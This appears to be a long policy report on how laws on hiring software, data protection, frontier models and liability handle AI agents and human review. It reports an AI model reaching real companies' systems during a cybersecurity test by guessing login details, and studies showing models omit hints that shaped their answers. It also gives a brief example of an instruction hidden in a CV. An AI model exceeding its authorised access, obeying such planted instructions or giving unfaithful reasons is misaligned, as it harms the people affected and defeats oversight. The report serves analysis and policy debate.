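| Profiles examined | 3,000 | 2,000 | |
| People messaged | 240 (8%) | 60 (3%) | 0.375 |
| Applicants | 100 | 25 | |
| Applicants offered an interview | 40 (40%) | 10 (40%) | 1.00 |

A New York-style audit would report a perfect ratio of 1.00, because the city's rule counts only people who have applied for a specific job. The large gap arose earlier, when the agent chose whom to message. To find it, the auditor would need a record of every profile the agent examined and each person's sex, which the company may not know.

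A yearly audit also relies on the system staying roughly the same. An agent may rank the same CV differently on two days, and its rankings may change when the model's maker updates the model. The auditor could run the same 100 CVs through the agent several times to measure how much the ranking varies, but the New York rule does not require this.

### How data protection regulators treat agents

Responsibility is simpler to assign under data protection law. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, treats an agent as a means of processing data, much like any other software, in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). The company that decides why and how to use the data remains responsible for it. If another firm supplies the agent as a service, that firm is usually a processor, which handles data on the company's behalf.

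The warehouse company therefore cannot blame the agent for an unlawful rejection. It must also know where the agent sends people's data, which is difficult if the agent picks its own tools. The AEPD expects the company to document these data flows and identify the role of each outside service.

Only some of an agent's actions are automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. The AEPD considers whether the effect on a person is significant, for example because it lasts a long time or excludes them from something. Leaving someone off a list of job candidates to contact is a less clear case than rejecting an applicant, because the person left off might never have applied, but they could still miss out on a job as a result.

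The AEPD's most practical advice is a security principle called the "rule of 2". An agent should not be able to do all three of these things without human supervision:

- process information from untrusted sources;
- access sensitive information;
- take actions automatically.

The hiring agent does all three, since it reads strangers' CVs, has access to the company's email and sends messages by itself. An applicant could hide an instruction in a CV telling the agent to rank them first or to forward the other applications. To follow the rule, the company could require a recruiter to approve every outgoing email, or keep the agent away from sensitive data. The rule comes close to requiring a human in the loop for some agents, but it is guidance on managing risk, not a separate legal duty.

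The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, also says organisations remain responsible for the agents they develop or use. It warns that they may define an agent's purpose too broadly so that it can do open-ended tasks. It would be harder to tell what data an agent needed if its purpose were "help with staffing" rather than "rank applicants for this vacancy". Mondaq's *Approaches of Turkish and International Authorities to Agentic AI* points out that the ICO's report is not formal guidance.

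Many employers have not understood the rules even for simpler tools. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO concluded that many of those using automated recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it or knowing which safeguards they needed. An employer that overlooks an automatic rejection by a simpler tool is even less likely to notice one among an agent's hundreds of actions.

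### Singapore's voluntary framework

Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, announced guidance specifically on AI agents in January 2026 and called it the first comprehensive guide of its kind for companies (*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026).

Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* describes the framework's four steps. A company should assess the risks and limit the agent's powers, make people accountable at critical points, apply technical controls throughout the agent's life, and inform and train its users. At the warehouse company, an obvious critical point would be just before the rejection emails go out.

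Singapore's framework for agentic AI suits agents better than a rule about a single decision because it starts with what the agent can do. But Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

### Why US bank guidance leaves agents out

In April 2026 the three main US bank regulators replaced most of their 2011 guidance on the risks of relying on statistical models. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) states in a footnote that generative and agentic AI are "not within the scope of this guidance" because they are new and changing quickly.

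Suppose a bank's agent collects a borrower's documents, runs a conventional credit-scoring model and drafts a refusal. SR 26-2 covers the scoring model but not the agent, even if the agent caused the refusal by miscopying the borrower's income. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act still requires the bank to give the borrower specific reasons for the refusal.

The exclusion has limited effect because the guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, concerns financial harm from faulty models and is not enforceable even for the models it covers. The Federal Reserve also tells banks to use their own risk management to choose suitable controls for anything the guidance does not cover, and regulators can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

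Still, banks get little help with how to test an agent. In April, KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) reported that the regulators planned to ask for information about AI, including agents. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

### What the laws on frontier models require

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models. Laws on them regulate the developer, regardless of how its customers use the model, and mainly address large-scale harm.

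The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. All providers have duties such as documenting their models, with some exceptions for open-source ones. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, protect them from theft, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations.

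A voluntary code of practice gives providers one way to show that they comply. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the code divides responsibility within a company into risk oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. "Oversight" here means supervising how the company manages risk, not having a person watch an agent and be able to stop it.

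California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

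SB 53 mentions human oversight only in its definition of catastrophic risk. One example is a model carrying out a cyberattack with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", if the attack could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The developer must explain how it manages that risk. It could choose to have a person approve certain actions, but the law does not require this.

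New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements but generally gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It does not require human oversight of a model's actions either.

### The test of the escaped agents

Several incidents in 2026 showed how hard it can be to apply these laws to an agent. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that a Google Gemini model accessed three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. It had found information online and guessed login details that it treated as within the scope of the test. Anthropic and OpenAI reported similar incidents.

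SB 53 probably would not require companies to report an incident like Google's if nobody was hurt, because its definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers injury, death or a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The EU's code of practice is broader and gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model.

It is less clear whether the AI Act covers a model still in testing. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not "testing in real world conditions". A developer could argue that it planned a laboratory test and that the escape was an accident. A regulator could answer that the exemption should not protect a test that reached real companies, and could cite a recital under which models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The regulator's argument fits the purpose of the law better,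 but no court has settled the question. US military rules also have a gap, because Directive 3000.09 excludes cyber capabilities.

The EU began enforcing these rules on 2 August 2026, when the Commission also gained the power to demand access to frontier models (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026). Its evaluation unit has 36 people, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), which is small for the number of models it may have to examine. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described incidents at AI labs as the first test of the Commission's powers.

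### Pledges and proposals that are not law

The incidents added to calls for new rules. The table compares the main pledges and proposals with the laws on frontier models.

| | Status in December 2026 | Main content | Must a person supervise an agent's actions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose chapter | Law, in force | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports | No |
| California, SB 53 | Law, in force | Risk frameworks and incident reports | No |
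| New York, RAISE Act | Law, starts January 2027 | Risk frameworks and incident reports | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary pledge, not law | Internal safety teams and outside auditors | No |
| Amodei's outline | Proposal, not law | Risk assessments, outside testing and power to block risky training | No |
| Manchester Compact | Planned agreement, not law | Human control, disclosure of incidents and independent checks | Possibly, but there is no agreed text |

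The six companies that signed the White House accord in September are due to have internal safety teams and outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The outside auditors would examine how a developer manages risk, so their work would not replace an independent bias audit of an employer's hiring agent.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that would put evaluators inside AI companies and make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would slow the development of more capable agents but would not determine who supervises an agent in use.

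The British plan is closest to a duty of human oversight. On 30 November the UK Prime Minister's Office said that Andy Burnham wanted countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will seek this agreement, called the Manchester Compact, during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. "Control" could mean approving an agent's actions, being able to switch it off or just having a government regulator, so the plan's value will depend on how it defines the word.

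### Would new rules duplicate old ones?

According to Soares, the EU's position is that regulators already have the tools they need. The case for this is good where an agent makes decisions about people. Data protection and discrimination law already cover the warehouse company's hiring agent, and the AI Act's high-risk rules will cover new versions from December 2027. A separate law on agents could make the company assess the same system again under slightly different definitions, without giving applicants any new protection.

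The objection is weaker when an agent causes harm without deciding anything about a person. Suppose the company tells its agent to cut storage costs, and the agent deletes the only copy of a customer's stock records. Cutting storage costs is not a high-risk use under the AI Act, the GDPR does not apply if the records contain no personal data, and the damage is far too small for SB 53 to cover. A rule requiring a person to approve an agent's irreversible actions, such as deleting records or transferring large sums, would add a safeguard that none of these laws requires.

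## Do human review and explanations catch the machine's errors?

Human reviewers catch some of a machine's errors, but in most experiments they miss many, and they also overrule the machine when it is right. Explanations help when they make an answer easy to check, but they can also make people trust wrong answers. Reviewers tend to do better if they see the original evidence and form their own view before seeing the machine's answer. The law requires only some of these practices, and none of the main laws requires proof that reviewers catch errors.

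### Trusting the machine too much or too little

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two forms of automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily. In errors of commission, people follow wrong advice, and in errors of omission, they miss a problem the system did not flag. A recruiter who reads the night-shift supervisor's CV but still accepts the software's wrong score makes an error of commission. Failing to notice a forged certificate that the software passed is an error of omission.

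The opposite problem, rejecting good advice from a machine, is called algorithm aversion and can be just as dangerous. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but that the crew rejected this output under extreme stress.

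A reviewer can trust the machine too much in some cases and too little in others, so even a high reversal rate doesn't show that she reviews well.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a reviewer must check 1,000 automated decisions a day and 2 per cent of them are wrong. She has to find 20 errors among 980 correct decisions. At 25 seconds a case, the work takes just under seven hours without a break, and she comes across an error about once every 21 minutes.

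If she catches half of the errors, she corrects 10 decisions. But if she also wrongly reverses 2 per cent of the decisions that were already correct, she adds about 20 new errors, and the day ends with about 30 wrong decisions instead of 20. At that catch rate, she improves the results only if she wrongly reverses fewer than about 1 per cent of the correct decisions.

If she spent three minutes on each case instead, she would get through only 139 in the same seven hours. A random 139 would contain about three errors. If the software flagged 139 low-confidence cases for her and these included 15 of the 20 errors, her time would be much better spent. But flagging would not help the night-shift supervisor if the software misread her dates and did not flag her case.

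Reviewers need information and authority as well as time. A reviewer who sees only a score will not learn that the software misread a date, and one who cannot reinstate anyone may find the mistake but leave it uncorrected. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's annotations. They were less likely to correct its errors when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI.

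The evidence on time pressure is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, notes that the effect of time pressure on automation bias may depend on the task. More time therefore doesn't guarantee a better review, although 25 seconds is too short to check a long work history.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

In the best-known critique of human oversight rules, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of official guidance and ten documents about controversial American risk-assessment tools. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement.

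Green first objects that most research shows people cannot perform the oversight these policies require. Police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges did depart from risk scores, but often to detain people whom the tool had recommended releasing, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Green also sees a contradiction in agencies adopting an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then asking the same staff to spot its mistakes.

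He also objects that ineffective oversight makes a bad system look acceptable. An agency can answer its critics by pointing to the human reviewer, then blame that reviewer when something goes wrong. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false face match, the companies behind the technology blamed the investigators. So did the police chief, although he had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

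Courts can make the same mistake. Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion, and it upheld one man's sentence because it would have been the same without the score. Green argues that a score is pointless unless it can change sentences, and that if it can, it still has to be accurate and fair.

Green would keep humans involved, but he proposes that an agency first justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and show by experiment that people make better decisions with it. The agency would test the arrangement on members of the public, then on its own staff, and would need approval from the public or an elected body before using it. A town council that wanted the CV software, for example, would have to test it with its own recruiters, and could use it with human oversight only if the results were good.

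The Detroit case shows that officials can use human oversight to deflect blame, but not how often they do. Green's first objection is easier to test, and researchers have since run several relevant experiments.

### Doctors with a faulty assistant

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

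The doctors offered flawed chatbot recommendations scored 73.3 per cent for their diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 per cent for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*, about 70 per cent of participants consulted the chatbot, although nobody had to.

Training did not make these doctors immune to the AI's errors. But the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether training helped. It also had no group that worked without AI. A simulated study of 223 health professionals, described in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, did compare AI-assisted work with unaided work, and found that wrong advice pushed accuracy below the unaided level.

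Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by a machine's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which made the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

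Most real systems should make fewer mistakes than that, but rarer mistakes may be harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A reviewer looking for 20 errors in 1,000 cases may do worse than the radiologists did.

A warning about specific cases can help. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors trained in AI six cases with ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations, three of them wrong. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation. The ratings came from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial cannot separate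 the effects of the two cues, and the traffic light could mislead doctors if all three models shared ChatGPT's error.

Doctors may also behave differently with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared clinical notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help and found no detectable difference between them. This suggests that the doctors did not simply copy the chatbot's assessments, but it does not show that they would have caught a serious error.

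### Recruiters with a biased assistant

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory system (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). It recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany to choose whom to hire for an adding task or whom to lend money to. Some had no AI advice, while others saw ratings from either a "generic" system that favoured men and Germans or a "fair" one that ignored sex and nationality.

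The participants were just as likely to follow the generic, discriminatory system as the fair one, so their review did not remove its bias. The generic system made them less likely to choose Italians. Male participants leaned towards women when they worked alone, but towards men when they saw the generic system's ratings. With the fair system, the men showed no overall preference for either sex, but German participants still favoured Germans.

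Participants also ignored a lot of good advice. They followed even the strongest recommendations only 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin. Bankers using the generic system averaged 109.8 points, about the same as bankers without AI, but would have earned 119.8 by following its advice. The experiment therefore found both automation bias and algorithm aversion in the same group.

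In follow-up interviews, participants generally put their employer's interests ahead of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the system. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that individual oversight is not enough and recommends monitoring final outcomes. A bias audit that tests only the software would miss any bias its users add or remove.

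An experiment at the University of Washington found a much stronger effect. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants picked three of five candidates to interview, and the four qualified candidates had equal credentials. *BiasLab* (2026) reports that people with advice from a racially biased system chose its preferred candidates up to 90 per cent of the time, while people without AI advice chose equally between groups. The equal credentials may explain much of the difference between the two studies' results, because participants could follow the advice without rejecting a better candidate. The Joint Research Centre's candidates differed in education, income and interview scores, so its participants had other reasons to prefer one candidate over another.

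### Cadets identifying aircraft

Evidence from military decision support is more encouraging. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile within seven or ten seconds. They compared the cadets with 702 young, university-educated civilians from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. Participants gave their own answer first, then saw advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst and could change it.

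In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task.

By the researchers' measure, both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. That figure may overstate algorithm aversion, because people counted as following advice only if they switched answers, which excluded anyone who already agreed with the AI.

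The cadets also switched more often when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5 per cent of trials) than when told that testing was still under way (4.6 per cent). The civilians barely distinguished between the two. Military training may explain the difference between the groups, but the cadets also knew more about AI, and the two surveys were three years apart.

The task made it easier for reviewers to catch the machine's errors than much real targeting work does. The cadets had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, whereas an officer with a ranked list of 90 buildings starts with the machine's answer. The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission, such as failing to notice a hospital that the software had left off a map.

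### When people and algorithms do better together

The best evidence against Green's pessimism comes from public administration. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681 in which some child protection workers could see an algorithm's predictions when deciding which cases to investigate. Access to the algorithm reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by 21 per cent and also reduced the agency's surveillance of Black children.

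The workers directed more investigations towards children at greater risk and did not follow the predictions mechanically. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers and the algorithm together would be more efficient and fairer than the algorithm alone. This is stronger evidence than a laboratory test because the decisions and the injuries were real. But the trial compared workers with and without the algorithm, so it does not show how many of the algorithm's errors they caught. Green wants agencies to run this kind of trial, so it supports his proposal but weakens his general claim about what people can do.

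Laboratory studies may exaggerate automation bias too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. The evidence was much weaker when experts did a task from their own work. Several of the other studies used paid online workers, who had little reason to check carefully. The radiologists are an important exception, since reading mammograms is a realistic task for them.

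Another reply to Green is that oversight has purposes besides catching errors. *Better together*, an article on fairness in the EU's AI Act, also considers its role in accountability and empathy. A recruiter can listen to an applicant explain that she left work to care for a dying parent, and can answer for the decision afterwards. That is a good reason to keep a person involved, unless that person has only 25 seconds and no power to change the result. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* warns that systems meant to save time can make officials more likely to defer and less able to detect failures.

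### Do explanations help people spot errors?

Studies of explanations have produced conflicting results, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). Some explanations help people use AI more efficiently, while others make them accept more wrong advice. Links to sources can reduce over-reliance, although few people open them to check the evidence.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) shows how much the type of explanation can matter. Participants answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with different kinds of AI support:

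| Support | Agreed when the AI was right | Corrected it when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer with probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

These figures imply that the AI was right on about 60 per cent of the questions. Participants who saw only its answers would have done better by copying all of them. Those who also saw a language model's explanations did better than the AI but still failed to correct more than half of its errors.

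Explanations work well for LSAT questions because a reader can check each step of an argument against the text. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than solving the problem alone. In the night-shift supervisor's case, the recruiter would learn very little from "insufficient experience" but could spot the misread date in seconds if the explanation were "six months as a supervisor, from this line of the CV".

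Practice does not necessarily teach people to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people did not learn to do so, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Green cites studies in which explanations increased trust in wrong advice, including explanations that were not based on how the algorithm worked.

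### Are a language model's stated reasons the real ones?

A language model can write a fluent explanation that leaves out what influenced its answer. Researchers test for this by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the hint changes the answer and whether the model mentions it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises studies in which models often used the hint without mentioning it. The paper also cites evidence that a model may keep producing reasoning long after it has settled on an answer.

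A model can omit some kinds of hint from its stated reasons much more often than others. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a test on 445 logic puzzles in which the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time but helpful ones less than 2 per cent of the time. DeepSeek-R1 dates from January 2025, so newer models may have different rates. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* notes, however, that stated reasons tend to be faithful when a model needs the written reasoning to solve the problem.

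This matters for the right to an explanation under the GDPR, which covers the procedure and principles "actually applied" to a person's data. Suppose the CV software uses a language model, which writes that an applicant "lacks leadership experience" when an employment gap had lowered her score. The company could pass on that explanation in good faith and still misinform her. It could check the explanation by running the same CV again without the gap. If the score rose from 31 to 58, the gap had affected it, even though the explanation left it out.

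### Which of these conditions does the law require?

The law is much clearer about who the reviewer should be and what that person may do than about how the review should work.

| Condition | What the evidence suggests | Legal requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to overrule | Without it, finding an error changes nothing | AI Act from December 2027; Colorado and California from January 2027 |
| Access to the original evidence | Easy checking reduces over-reliance | Colorado requires it; EU data protection guidelines recommend it |
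| Training | May help, but trained doctors still made errors | AI Act and Colorado |
| Enough time | Mixed results, depending on the task | No minimum time per case |
| Deciding before seeing the advice | Reduces over-reliance | None |
| Warnings about doubtful cases | Improved doctors' scores by 7.6 points, combined with an accuracy cue | No specific duty |
| Proof that reviewers catch errors | Shows whether the arrangement works | None |

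The missing requirement that reviewers decide before seeing the software's output would be one of the easiest to add. A recruiter could read a CV and record "interview" or "reject" before seeing the software's score. This would take longer than clicking "confirm", so a company might do it only for borderline cases and a random sample of the rest.

Regulators could also judge oversight by its results. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) gives examples of checklist items that inspectors might use for Article 14 of the AI Act, such as whether the overseer has been trained and whether the system has a stop button. A company could meet every item on such a checklist even if its recruiter missed all of the system's errors. The Parliament Magazine article calls for mandatory tests of human oversight instead.

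Such a test can be simple. The warehouse company could mix 100 CVs that the software had misread and 100 that it had scored correctly into the recruiter's normal work. If the recruiter caught 40 of the errors and wrongly reversed five of the correct decisions, the company would know that its human check missed 60 per cent of the errors. It could then change the screen, the time allowed or the software, and run the test again.

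## What applies where no specific rule exists?

Where no oversight, explanation or audit duty applies, people must rely on general law, which mostly provides remedies after harm has occurred. Discrimination law can hold a company liable for biased software, public law can stop an unlawful government system, and product liability law can compensate people injured by software. These laws don't normally entitle people to have a human review their case. For military AI, the contract with the supplier may contain the only specific limits, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that such limits are fragile.

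### Proving bias from the outside

If the warehouse company operates in an American state with no law on hiring software, the night-shift supervisor probably has no claim, because it is generally legal for private employers to reject people by mistake. The women whom the software marked down for employment gaps have a better chance, because federal law prohibits both deliberate job discrimination and disparate impact, where a neutral practice disadvantages a group and the employer cannot justify it.

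To win, a woman must identify a particular practice and show that it caused the disparity. The company can then defend the practice as related to the job and necessary for the business. If that defense succeeds, she can still win by showing that the company refused a less discriminatory alternative that would have worked as well.

She may never get past the first step, because only the company and its vendor have the results for all 1,000 applicants. A court can order the company to hand over this data, but normally only after she has described a plausible case without it. The statute does help with opaque systems by letting her challenge the whole decision process as a single practice if nobody can separate its elements for analysis.

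EU law is slightly more generous to claimants. Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove there was none. In 2012, the CJEU held that Galina Meister, a rejected job applicant, had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else. But a national court could count the employer's refusal to disclose anything as one of the facts that suggested discrimination.

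### Mobley v. Workday

In the best-known American case, Derek Mobley sued the recruitment software maker Workday, rather than an employer, in 2023. He alleged that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). Hale's *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (2026) reports his claim that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

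Workday replied that it was not the employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco let the disparate-impact claims proceed because employers had allegedly delegated the work of rejecting applicants to Workday, which would make it their agent. She dismissed the intentional-discrimination claim. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed older applicants to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 did. A ruling in June 2026 also let claims under California law proceed because Workday has its headquarters there, as Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports.

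Workday is now trying to stop applicants from suing as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings from 10 November. One opposes nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability claims, which Workday says could include millions of people. The other asks Lin to end the joint age claim. Each member must show that Workday's AI "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them, and Workday says there is no evidence that it did. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) gives the hearing date as 9 March 2027. No court has decided whether the software discriminates, nearly four years after Mobley sued.

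Workday's objection may be factually correct, since more than 11,500 organisations use its software and each chooses which features to switch on. But applicants cannot see those settings, so they may not know whether an algorithm was used. A notice like the one Colorado will require would at least give them that information.

### The federal retreat

Applicants also have less help from the federal government than they used to. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. By the end of September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the main federal agency that handles job discrimination, had closed its remaining complaints based only on disparate impact. In December the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive its funding.

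Congress has not changed the employment statute, so people like Mobley can still sue, but they no longer have the commission to investigate for them. The commission can demand an employer's records before anyone goes to court, which a rejected applicant cannot do.

The administration argues that disparate-impact liability pushes employers to balance their results by race instead of judging people individually. That can happen, particularly if an employer treats the four-fifths rule as a quota. But without disparate-impact liability, plaintiffs would have to prove that someone meant to discriminate, and discrimination law would miss most cases in which a company bought biased software without knowing it was biased.

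### Two government systems that broke the law

Governments must act within their legal powers and respect people's rights, so a court can stop a government's automated system even if no law on AI applies to it. A Dutch court stopped System Risk Indication (SyRI), which combined government records, such as those on tax, benefits, housing and debts, to flag people who might be committing fraud. Authorities used it in poorer neighbourhoods, kept the risk model secret and did not automatically tell people that it had flagged them.

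Civil rights groups sued, and on 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. But it found the law too opaque for anyone to check whether the intrusion was proportionate or whether the model discriminated against poor people and migrants. The court declared the legislation non-binding even though officials reviewed the matches before issuing a risk report. The government did not appeal.

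Australia's Robodebt scheme had a simpler fault. From 2015 the government compared people's yearly income, from tax records, with the fortnightly income they had reported while claiming benefits. If it lacked fortnightly figures, it often divided the yearly total by 26. A woman who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year and nothing for the other half would average A$1,000 a fortnight. If she claimed benefits only while she had no work, the calculation made it look as if she had hidden A$1,000 for each fortnight she claimed. She then had to prove that she owed nothing, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

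The benefits law required a recipient's actual fortnightly income, so an average could not establish a debt by itself. Members of an appeals tribunal had said so in individual cases since 2017, but the tribunal did not publish those decisions and the department kept using averages to raise debts. In November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded that her debt was invalid. The next year it settled a class action for about A$1.8 billion, including refunds, cancelled debts and A$112 million in compensation. A royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel" in 2023, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

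An explanation duty would have helped the Dutch claimants more than the Australian ones. Robodebt's formula was already understandable, and a human reviewer who applied it would have reached the same unlawful result. But the Australians got money back, whereas the Dutch ruling only ended the legislation.

### When software injures someone

The EU's revised product liability directive covers software, including AI, for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It exempts free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer that was not careless is still liable for a defective product, including when its own later update caused the defect.

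Suppose an update makes the warehouse company's self-driving forklift hit a worker. If she presents a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the software's logs, while protecting trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the forklift was defective. The court can also presume a defect, or that the defect caused her injury, if she shows that the point is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.

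The directive does not treat a lost job, discrimination or an invasion of privacy as damage in itself, so it would not help the night-shift supervisor. It also excludes data used for professional purposes, so it would not cover the stock records that the company's AI agent deleted in the earlier example. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate AI liability proposal that would have made evidence about high-risk systems easier to obtain in claims over other kinds of harm.

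Courts will often dismiss lawsuits by victims of military AI. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, victims' families sued the United States and companies involved in building the ship's air-defence system. An American appeals court dismissed the case in 1992, ruling that US law bars claims over wartime combat and that the companies were protected too. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the Iranian victims in a settlement with Iran, without accepting legal liability.

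Suing in another country is no easier, because international law generally stops one state's courts from hearing claims over what another state's armed forces did in a war. Governments can also withhold evidence as a state secret. The AI Act does not fill this gap because it excludes military uses.

### What Anthropic refused to allow

A supplier's contract can set limits that no legislature has enacted. *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (N.D. Cal. 2026) describes how this approach failed at the Pentagon (also called the Department of War).

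US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these prohibitions.

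In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a new clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

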